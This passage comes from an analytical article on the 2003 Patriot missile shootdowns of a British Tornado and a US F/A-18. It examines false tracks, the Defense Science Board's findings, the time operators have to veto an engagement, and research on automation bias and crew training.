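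Postol also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty. Each one should have searched only a limited area around its expected target, but Postol said that in both shootdowns they made large course corrections to reach aircraft on very different paths. This would explain how interceptors sent after a nonexistent missile could hit an F/A-18. White's father told CBS News that, according to Navy officials, White radioed that the missiles were tracking, turned, and saw them turn too. That shows the interceptors were homing on the aircraft by the end, but they would have done the same if the battery had aimed at it from the start.

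The best support for the hypothesis is a similar failure in the first week of the 1991 Gulf War, when stray signals from American equipment caused Patriot batteries to fire at targets that did not exist. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists radar aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and communications systems among the sources. The signals entered through the unprotected back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software processed them as targets. The Department counted 20 false detections and found reports of 22 or 24 missiles fired at them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so no soldier decided whether to fire. The Army then changed the software, fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars and gave the firing decision back to operators. The Department found no engagements of false targets after 23 January.

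Official sources on the 2003 war partly support Postol's claim of interference from other Patriot radars. The command in charge of the Patriots reported that electronic signals had interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter, according to the Arms Control Association. Hawley, who had read documents from the official inquiries, was more definite about interference. Neither identified other Patriot radars as the source. John Pike, director of GlobalSecurity, thought they were a likely source because the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

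Riggs reported that Raytheon's trainer could not make the equipment reproduce the false tracks for practice, which suggests that the tracks depended on something outside the battery. But Riggs's sources said that false tracks continued in exercises at Fort Bliss after the war, so conditions in Iraq cannot be the whole explanation. Several Patriot radars may well have been running together there too.

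The British board attributed the Tornado's loss to the aircraft's actual flight path, its silent transponder and the broad criteria, so Postol's hypothesis isn't needed to explain it. The board's published summary does not mention false tracks. For the F/A-18, interference of some kind is the best available explanation, but outsiders cannot check it because the Army's inquiry reports are secret and the battalion's data recorders were apparently not working. The Defense Science Board heard an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 incident in March 2004, but its public summary does not mention interference or false tracks.

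### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 under Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its full report is secret, but the Board published a short summary dated January 2005. In the summary, the Board wrote that the incidents generally involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It did not say how much each shortfall had contributed to either shootdown.

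Besides the weakness of IFF, the Board found that air-defence units shared too little information. It wrote that the necessary links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although planners tended to assume that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

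The Board also criticised how the Army operated Patriot, as well as the system's displays and software. Crews relied on a largely automatic system, which would be necessary under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each engagement.

Its recommendations followed from these findings:

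- The Pentagon should find and fix the Mode 4 problem, and add other protection such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- It should give air-defence units a better shared picture of the sky.
- The Army should change how it operates Patriot so that crews have more oversight and control of major actions, with new software, displays and training to match.
- It should keep its existing batteries in good order while it gradually introduced parts of MEADS, the planned successor, whose batteries would have three radars with all-round coverage and better links to other systems.

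Giving operators more control would help little without a better picture of the airspace, because an operator who has only the computer's label to go on can take longer to decide without making a better decision. Coyle told SpaceNews that commanders should let crews know which aircraft were likely to fly over them. Coyle also thought that operators could take a larger part in the decision without slowing it much.

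Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. This may be literally true of the Tornado, which met the criteria programmers had put into the computer. But it is a weak defence, because the Board listed the software and displays among the things that needed to change. In December 2004, the U.S. Army had already announced software improvements for better "identification, classification and correlation" of objects in the air, and satellite radio to connect battalions with higher headquarters.

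### Warnings before the war

The Army had seen most of these faults before 2003. Phantom targets had appeared in 1991, and a 1996 Pentagon report quoted by CBS News described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. Coyle wrote in 1995 that differences between the services' message formats and methods of matching tracks had caused problems in recent tests.

The errors kept appearing in exercises. A military spokesperson told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000, and that there were more simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002. CBS News also reported trouble in 1997, and described one exercise in which a battery would have shot down four F-16s flying together if its missiles had been real. The Army still declared Patriot ready for Iraq. Coyle told CBS News that the programme had put hitting targets first and given less money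 and attention to the problem of friendly fire.

Hawley wrote in 2007 that operational tests had also shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it, so soldiers could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

In the months before the invasion, a battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, but according to an Army briefing that Riggs quoted, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw. Battalion 5-52 was seeing false tracks on its own screens and reporting them daily, but its soldiers had no reliable way to tell which tracks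 were false.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that the way the armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents. Ding accepts that human error played a part, but argues that the development of these systems "set end-users up to fail". The record before 2003 supports that view, because testers had found the misclassification problem and the operators were the last to learn of it.

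### What the operators could check

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol on the screen, heading towards their position, and got no reply to their IFF query. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm that the track was a missile, but the computer had already used it to classify the track, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice. Mode 1 might have provided separate evidence, and a view of the wider air battle very probably would have, but the battery had neither.

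Crews also knew little about how the computer reached its conclusions. The Army's information paper described general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data (the settings loaded before a battle) and how it affected the fight as "minimal". A soldier who didn't know how loose the missile criteria were had no particular reason to doubt a track that met them.

In the F/A-18's case, two batteries and a battalion headquarters agreed that the object was a missile. Their agreement was not strong evidence, because they had not checked the object in different ways. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software and exchanged reports as they went, so a fault in one could easily appear in the others or influence how their crews read the screen.

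Echo Battery's crew had one more check available, the table of track data, but the missiles launched before they could open it. Whether it would have saved White depends on what caused the error. If the computer had mislabeled a real aircraft, the table would have shown an aircraft's speed, and the crew could have seen the mistake. If interference had created the track, the table would have shown the speed the computer had calculated for it, which could well have been a missile's speed and given the crew another reason to fire.

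## Can a person catch a machine's error in seconds?

Echo Battery's missiles launched before its crew could open the table of track data. If radar interference caused the error, the table might have misled them anyway. An operator supervising a fast machine needs enough time to check it and evidence that can reveal its mistakes. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of each. Experiments, some as recent as 2026, have measured how people respond when a machine gives them bad advice.

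### A time budget for the veto

To stop a mistaken engagement, an operator has to notice the alert, check the track, decide what it is and press the right control. All four steps have to fit inside the veto window:

*notice + check + decide + act < veto window*

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan estimated that the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They thought this was too little time to recognize a false target or ask anyone else whether a track was friendly.

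In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) measured how long volunteers took to check objects on a simulated radar screen. The volunteers clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, identification response and other data, then followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. This took 9 to 15 seconds per object on average, and the researchers used 12 seconds as a typical figure. A Patriot operator who opens the table of track data does a similar job.

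The table below applies these figures to two cases. The 60 seconds for a suspected anti-radiation missile is the Ministry of Defence's rough figure for the Tornado crew. The times for noticing, deciding, acting and calling another unit are invented for illustration.

| Step | Ballistic missile (seconds) | Suspected anti-radiation missile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 | 3 |
| Check the track data | 12 | 12 |
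| Call another unit | not attempted | 45 |
| Decide | 3 | 3 |
| Press the control | 2 | 2 |
| **Total needed** | **20** | **65** |
| **Time available** | **15** | **60** |

The operator doesn't have time for every step in either case, and will cut the checking first. To veto an engagement, an operator has to notice it and press a control, but can stop it or let it go ahead without checking anything. With a ballistic missile, the other steps leave 7 seconds for the check, which is too short even for a 9-second check. The operator could perhaps read the target's speed and height in that time, but could not work through the data properly.

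With a suspected anti-radiation missile, the crew can check the track data with 40 seconds to spare, but they don't have enough time to call another unit. The call is the only step that could bring in evidence from outside the battery. A crew in a hurry would tend to skip it and only check the track data, which relies on the same radar and computer that made the mistake.

The budget also assumes that the operator has only one track to classify. Kaza and colleagues gave volunteers two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and analysed results from the 18 volunteers who finished enough of the work. Someone who followed the decision tree correctly would recognise 87% of the hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile. At 12 seconds each, however, a person can classify only ten objects in two minutes, and the experimenters' software labelled any left over at random.

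A simple model built on those assumptions matched the volunteers' measured error rates to within ten percentage points. With 15 objects, it gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20% for a person and the random labels together. Both are slightly worse than the 81% and 18% of the study's crude automatic classifier, which the person was supposed to improve on.

Cummings and colleagues describe a similar limit in an earlier experiment on Tomahawk cruise missiles. Operators who supervised 16 missiles in flight performed significantly worse, and understood the situation less well, than those who supervised 8 or 12. All the operators gave only high-level instructions rather than flying the missiles by hand.

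### What a check is worth

More time helps only if the operator can use it to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in 2003, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Suppose crews had checked each target before firing, and the checks had caught half the friendly aircraft but also wrongly stopped 10% of the engagements against missiles. On average, the checks would have saved one aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through.

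If the check catches a fraction *c* of the friendly aircraft and wrongly stops a fraction *f* of the real engagements, it saves 2*c* aircraft and lets 9*f* missiles through, assuming that every interceptor would otherwise have hit its target. The next table varies both rates. In its last two rows, the hostile and non-hostile objects in Kaza and colleagues' experiment stand in for missiles and friendly aircraft.

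| Kind of check | Friendly aircraft caught | Real engagements wrongly stopped | Aircraft saved, of 2 | Missiles let through, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Same evidence, more suspicious operator | 80% | 33% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Much better evidence | 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Kaza and colleagues' decision tree, followed correctly | 95% | 13% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The same tree with 15 objects in two minutes | 80% | 25% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

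The operator in the second row is no better at telling missiles from aircraft than the one in the first, but vetoes on weaker suspicion. This saves more aircraft but lets two more missiles through. An order to "be more careful" could have this effect if it came with no new information. Better evidence improves both results. Time also matters: the overloaded operator in the last row has the same decision tree as the unhurried one but lets about twice as many missiles through.

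The value of a check also depends on how much harm a missile would do. Suppose each missile that gets through is *k* times as bad as the loss of a friendly aircraft. The check then does more good than harm only if 2*c* is greater than 9*fk*, or *c*/*f* is greater than 4.5*k*. In the starting example *c*/*f* is 5, so the check is worthwhile only if a missile is at most about 1.1 times as bad as a lost aircraft. If a missile is ten times as bad, *c*/*f* has to exceed 45, and even the check with much better evidence does as much harm as good.

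The answer depends on the mix of targets. The crews saw far more false missiles on their screens than the two they fired at. If two real missiles and nine friendly aircraft had reached the point of firing, *c*/*f* would need to exceed only about 0.22*k*, and the check in the starting example would be worthwhile even if letting a missile through were 20 times as bad as losing an aircraft.

In the starting example, an independent check that reports "friendly aircraft" will be right about 10 times for every 9 times it is wrong, so the track has only a 53% chance of being friendly. An operator who vetoes on that evidence will wrongly stop an engagement almost half the time.

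If a second check with the same error rates gives the same result, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance rises to 85%. But if the second check relies on the same radar data and makes the same errors, the chance stays at 53%, and the operator has spent another 12 seconds without learning anything.

### How readily people accept a machine's mistake

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person sorted ten aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of their wings and tail, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

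In the five easier trials, participants could check the AI's advice by comparing the picture with a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials with advice, and the public in 9%. Those trials include ones where the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the cadets would follow it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

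So most people in both groups resisted the machine's mistakes, even in a hurry. Part of the gap between the groups may come from differences in skill. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain it, but they did not test this. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so their apparent deference to machines may partly be deference to advice in general.

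Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The cadets did 1,180 easier trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice, so roughly 519 of the easier trials would have had advice. The comparison covers 516, nearly all of them.

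People deferred to the machine far more often in an experiment that left them unsure of what they had seen. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could answer again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

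When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They still used some judgment, since they were more likely to reverse an answer that was wrong. If they had reversed 58% of their answers regardless of which were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Those who changed their answer had also been less confident in it than those who kept theirs.

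Time pressure cannot explain this result, because the image stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted to think. A longer veto window would not have helped these people much, since the evidence they needed was already gone. In the West Point experiment, the participants had the evidence in front of them and a guide that told them how to read it. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they support the idea that people resist a machine best when they can see for themselves that it is wrong.

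Even so, experts can still miss a machine's error when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But a mammogram takes more interpretation than the shape of a wing, and the initial run of correct suggestions had given the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

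Improving a computer may make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The improved system may still make fewer mistakes overall, but its designers can't assume that operators will catch errors as well as before.

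Displays that save time can also remove details an operator needs to check the machine's work. Cummings and colleagues describe two tools for helping military staff assign missiles to missions. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements, and users found it too much work. The other showed the information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices, but users felt it hid too much to let them understand the problem fully.

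### Consent compared with veto

Researchers call the arrangement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode *management by consent*, and the one in its automatic mode *management by exception*.

Cummings and Mitchell tested an operator veto in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each used one of four versions of the software to supervise four simulated drones that had to attack a list of targets on schedule. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it showed a box that let the operator veto the action. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the list.

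The operators with the veto scored best on questions about what was happening, presumably because they had less to do and more time to watch. Yet they let the drones destroy more cancelled targets than operators using the two intermediate versions did. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, since the operators with the veto did not compare the computer's next shot with their updated orders. The operators had up to 30 seconds, twice the Patriot estimate, and the correct information was on their screens.

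The experiment is too small to prove much about the veto. Only three people used each version, the difference between versions was not statistically significant, and people who fired the weapons manually also hit more cancelled targets. Workload had a clearer effect, with participants destroying seven wrong targets when their plans changed often and one when their plans changed little.

Operators can consent to a machine's action without checking it properly. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each flight contained a conflict, either between the goals in an instruction or in the way the aircraft's automation would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the instruction was sensible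 but the automation implemented it wrongly.

Other comparisons slightly favour consent. According to Cummings and Mitchell, Ruff and colleagues had people supervise up to four drones and found the best performance and awareness under management by consent, but a later study by the same group found no difference. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, the computer found and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. Having to take part in the decision may have kept them more alert.

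The more dependable advantage of requiring consent is that the battery holds fire when nobody acts, and Kaza and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of its size. Suppose operators follow the decision tree correctly but reach only two-thirds of the tracks. With nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, they would on average save 1.3 aircraft and let 0.8 missiles through in automatic mode. Working at the same speed in semi-automatic mode, they would save 1.9 aircraft but let 3.8 missiles through. Which result is better again depends on the mix of targets.

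Operators with a veto must also decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the "dilemma of management by exception". They studied it by preparing working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to use a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. The dilemma is harsher for a Patriot operator. Vetoing at the first doubt will sometimes stop a shot that was needed, but firmer evidence may arrive only after the missile has left.

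### Staying ready during a long watch

The time budget allowed 3 seconds to notice an alert, which is optimistic for an operator who has been watching a quiet screen for hours. Cummings and colleagues point out that military work often consists of long inactivity followed by short, intense periods in which people have to reorient themselves before they can decide anything. If reorienting adds 10 seconds to the first step, a Patriot operator needs 18 seconds to notice, decide and press the button, even without checking the track, which is 3 seconds more than the 15-second window allows.

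*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many drones one person can supervise, with and without the time that drones spend waiting for the operator's attention. Including all these delays cut the estimate by up to 67%. The largest source of delay was loss of situation awareness, when operators no longer knew what was going on and had to work it out again. This kind of delay cut capacity by 36% even when the drones ran themselves and the operator handled only exceptions. The percentages come from a simulation of drone control and don't carry over to a Patriot battery, but an operator who has only a veto still faces the delay.

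Fatigue can also affect how sure people are of their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people searching for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. With it, their ability to detect threats held up as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. Misplaced confidence is dangerous even if a crew's accuracy has not changed, because the crew needs doubt to start a check.

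Short experiments often don't test whether people can stay alert, because participants know when to pay attention. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw drones in ten 40-second videos. A sound marked the start of a critical situation, and ten seconds later they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. The timing resembles a veto window, but someone who expects an emergency every minute is in a very different state of alertness from a soldier near the end of a quiet shift.

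### When automation improves the decision

Automation can also make decisions better as well as faster. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) tested teams in a virtual-reality drone task with a high workload. When the AI marked the right answer, accuracy rose substantially, and majority votes were correct 92% of the time in groups of two and 99% in groups of eight. A larger group is a weaker safeguard when the AI's cue is false and all the members can see it.

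The US Air Force reported gains in a more realistic setting, a four-day simulated combat exercise. According to TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025), AI software sped up operators' target decisions and reduced their mental workload. Faster decisions give a crew more time to check, provided that commanders don't use the time saved to give them more targets. Speed alone doesn't show how many errors the operators caught.

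Kaza and colleagues found a way to make better use of a person's limited time. In their second experiment, a computer looked at batches of 30 objects and sent some to a human. One version always sent the same number without considering which objects were doubtful. The other sent the objects for which a human decision was likely to help most, rarely more than nine in two minutes. Together, the computer and the 14 participants included in the analysis made significantly less serious errors under the second version.

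A system like this could flag two doubtful tracks for a Patriot crew and leave the obvious missiles to the computer. But the software would have to detect when its classifications were uncertain. The Tornado met the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so software that judged its confidence by those criteria might not have flagged the plane for the crew.

### From volunteers to combat crews

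Laboratory experiments are good at showing what causes an error. Holbrook and colleagues could make the robot disagree at random and see how often people changed their answers, which nobody could do with a real battery. Their results are much harder to use for predicting how often a trained crew would make the same mistake.

Real crews may make fewer mistakes than people in experiments, partly because they care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The other four all used experts on work that suited them, and three further studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*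 reports that image-recognition AI made little difference to decisions to shoot in simple simulated battles where people trusted their own eyes. However, the radiologists' results show that expertise does not reliably prevent these mistakes, and a Patriot operator cannot see the target directly.

Real crews may also do worse than volunteers in experiments. Wrong advice is common in experiments because researchers need enough errors to measure. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' study was useless, and Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in 30% of its later suggestions. A combat crew may see hundreds of correct labels for every serious error. They may also believe that waiting will kill them, a danger that volunteers at a screen don't face.

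Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission. The soldiers ranked poor understanding of how the system works first and automation bias seventh. This may mean that laboratory studies overstate the bias, but people who accept a machine's answer too readily are also unlikely to notice that they do. Warrant officers who specialised in the system's technical side worried more about automation bias than other soldiers did, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

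## What did investigators conclude about the crews' trust and training?

In 2019, Patriot soldiers ranked poor understanding of the system as their top problem. Researchers working for the Army had reached a similar conclusion fifteen years earlier, after studying why crews in Iraq believed the computer.

Their study began with a 2004 email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, who asked how crews could become vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached John Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later recalled that the shootdowns had not surprised him.

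### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane thought operators had shown a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation", and the study took the name Patriot Vigilance from this complaint. Boards of inquiry had already examined what each person did. Vane wanted to know how air-defence units had reached a point where, as Hawley put it in 2007, "those incidents were almost inevitable". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and work. They briefed Vane that October.

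Investigators could use these methods to identify plausible causes but not to measure how much each one mattered. The boards' reports are also secret, so outsiders know them mainly through the phrases Hawley has quoted.

Hawley had argued against relying on automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation of his own views. But he had written his warnings years earlier. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, told the Army that operators who hand tasks to a computer may be slow to notice something abnormal and may no longer have the skill to step in. He had also written an unpublished paper on the subject in 1992. A warrant officer who had investigated the shootdowns read that paper years later and told him it "predicted everything".

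### Operators who became supervisors

In earlier air-defence systems, people did most of the work of watching the sky, choosing targets and giving orders. Over 25 years, engineers moved more of these tasks into Patriot's computer, and the crew kept whatever was left. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation", which means automating whatever possible without considering the effect on the people who use the system. He says Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what tasks remained, whether people could do them or how to train for them.

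The most important remaining task was to notice when the computer was wrong. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22. An army automates a task because it thinks a computer does it better than a person, then relies on a person to judge whether the computer has done it properly. A person needs to know more about the system to make that judgment than to run it.

Hawley and colleagues follow Sheridan in dividing a supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. Headquarters and standing procedures had settled most of the planning and instructions before a track appeared on a Patriot screen. The crew mainly had to monitor and intervene, and people do both badly. After about half an hour, even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching a display on which little is happening.

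Patriot's automatic mode gave crews especially little to do. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. As Breaking Defense points out, nearly everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and one miss could have killed millions. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley complains that its automatic mode is almost all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. The Army changed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which automatic fire seemed to have worked well against Iraq's Scud missiles.

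### How much did the crews trust the computer?

The apparent success of 1991 also affected what soldiers learned to believe about Patriot. According to Hawley, the culture of Patriot units emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He reported in Armed Forces Journal that the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". In his view, the crews' automation bias was the last in a chain of causes that others had started.

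"Absolute trust" probably overstates how much the battalion that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 trusted its Patriot system, since its soldiers had been reporting false missiles for weeks. By the day after the shootdown, Echo Battery's officers distrusted the screen enough to ignore fifteen missiles on it. Those missiles were apparently false, but if they had been real, ignoring them could have killed the people the battery was defending.

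Hawley and colleagues wanted operators to have "situation-specific trust", relying on the computer where tests had shown it to be dependable and checking it more carefully elsewhere. Developers would first have to find out where the computer fails and tell the crews, which they had not done before the war. Hawley and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether even well-prepared operators could make these distinctions in practice.

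### Training that drilled routines

The Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Drills suit jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, such as setting up the equipment, but in an air battle the right action depends on what appears on the screen. Patriot units trained soldiers for both in much the same way. They also graded soldiers on individual tasks, so someone could pass every task and still be, in the researchers' word, "clueless" about how to fight the battle as a whole.

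Passing such tests can also make crews think they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines. Hawley and colleagues call this overconfidence "experiosclerosis," a term they borrow from the researchers Klein and Pierce.

The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and asked the Army to "re-look the level of expertise required to operate such a lethal system". Hawley's team deliberately used the word "expertise" too, because more hours of training don't necessarily produce it. They meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using broad technical and tactical knowledge.

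In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew could have had reasons to wait, even without new equipment, if they had known that the missile criteria were very broad, that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, and that the computer often corrected its own labels. With a missile symbol heading towards them, they might still have fired.

### Twelve years of watching for missiles

In a 2003 briefing obtained by Government Executive, the Army acknowledged that Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles. As a result, some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

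The admission is important because the crews in Iraq faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles. They had practised most for missiles, which also gave them the least time for doubt. The briefing did not claim that this had caused the shootdowns, but a crew with little practice in tracking aircraft would have been less likely to recognise one that the system displayed as a missile.

The Army had made the problem worse in other ways. After the 1991 war, according to Hawley, it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion shelters.

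### How long it takes to become an expert

Hawley and colleagues compared the preparation of US Patriot operators with that of Israeli Patriot officers and US air traffic controllers. The Israeli figures are minimums, and the US Patriot figures are estimates the researchers made after talking to experienced personnel.

| Job | Courses | Experience in the unit or control centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
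| US Patriot officer | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19 weeks, over half on maintenance | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| US air traffic controller | 4 months | 24 to 36 months | 28 to 40 months |

The researchers also cite an estimate that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to reach an entry level of expertise in a complex skill. A US officer could take charge of a console after a third of that time.

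The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Israeli officers first qualify as enlisted operators and their total includes general training for officers. It also does not measure results, so it cannot show that longer training prevents mistakes. Hawley and colleagues cautioned that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic controllers necessarily had the right answer.

The researchers also thought the kind of practice mattered. In what psychologists call deliberate practice, an expert watches the trainee closely, explains why each decision was good or bad, and lets the trainee try again. Much of the training the researchers saw in Patriot units was closer to "free play", in which crews worked through a simulated battle with little supervision or feedback.

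### What the Army changed

Hawley's team advised Vane to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers would make the firing decisions. It also recommended developing more expert crews and command teams. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations soon afterwards.

The Army acted on the first recommendation partly by changing the software. In Iraq, commanders had kept launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing, and White died after an officer took the launchers off standby without intending to fire. A new feature called Weapon Safe had the same purpose but required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley called it "a step back from fully automated engagement operations" in Armed Forces Journal.

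The Army also tested a larger command team. An upgrade called PDB-6 came with a fire coordination centre in the battalion's command post, which would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the shelters if it worked well. Hawley described this as an implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job. A larger team could gather more information about a track, but its members would also need time to talk to one another.

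How much time operators would have is uncertain. Hawley put the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence put it at about a minute. Hawley gave no source and mentioned his figure while discussing ballistic missiles, although the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The ministry's figure is more credible as a measure of the whole decision because it comes from a published account of a formal inquiry.

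The changes to training were more modest. Instructors added incidents like those in Iraq to their lessons and taught soldiers how to query the computer's classification of a track. Breaking Defense reported in an article on Hawley's work that the Army had "reformed and increased" the training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses and unit training had not become substantially longer, and that most changes were additions to old courses.

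Adding the incidents from Iraq to training may also have had limited value. Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006 that crews would come to see such an incident as one more fault with a known answer, although the next surprise would probably be different. They also thought a simulated battle lost its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognised it and learned to beat the exercise.

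Hawley's team tested a more ambitious programme with soldiers from 5-52, the battalion that had shot down White. It used deliberate practice, with expert operators as instructors, and Hawley reported positive results. Afterwards, units could buy extra training equipment like that used in the trial, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

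Even with a better course, few soldiers would have become experts, because they changed jobs too often to spend enough time at the consoles. Hawley and colleagues suggested that the Army treat its operators more like its helicopter pilots, many of whom are warrant officers who spend their careers flying while other officers move on to staff work and command.

### What later tests found

The Army developed PDB-6 to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq, and Hawley's team helped evaluate it. In the months before the main test in 2006, the soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. These conditions included lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly.

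The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. After testing the next version, PDB-6.5, DOT&E concluded that the system's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training."

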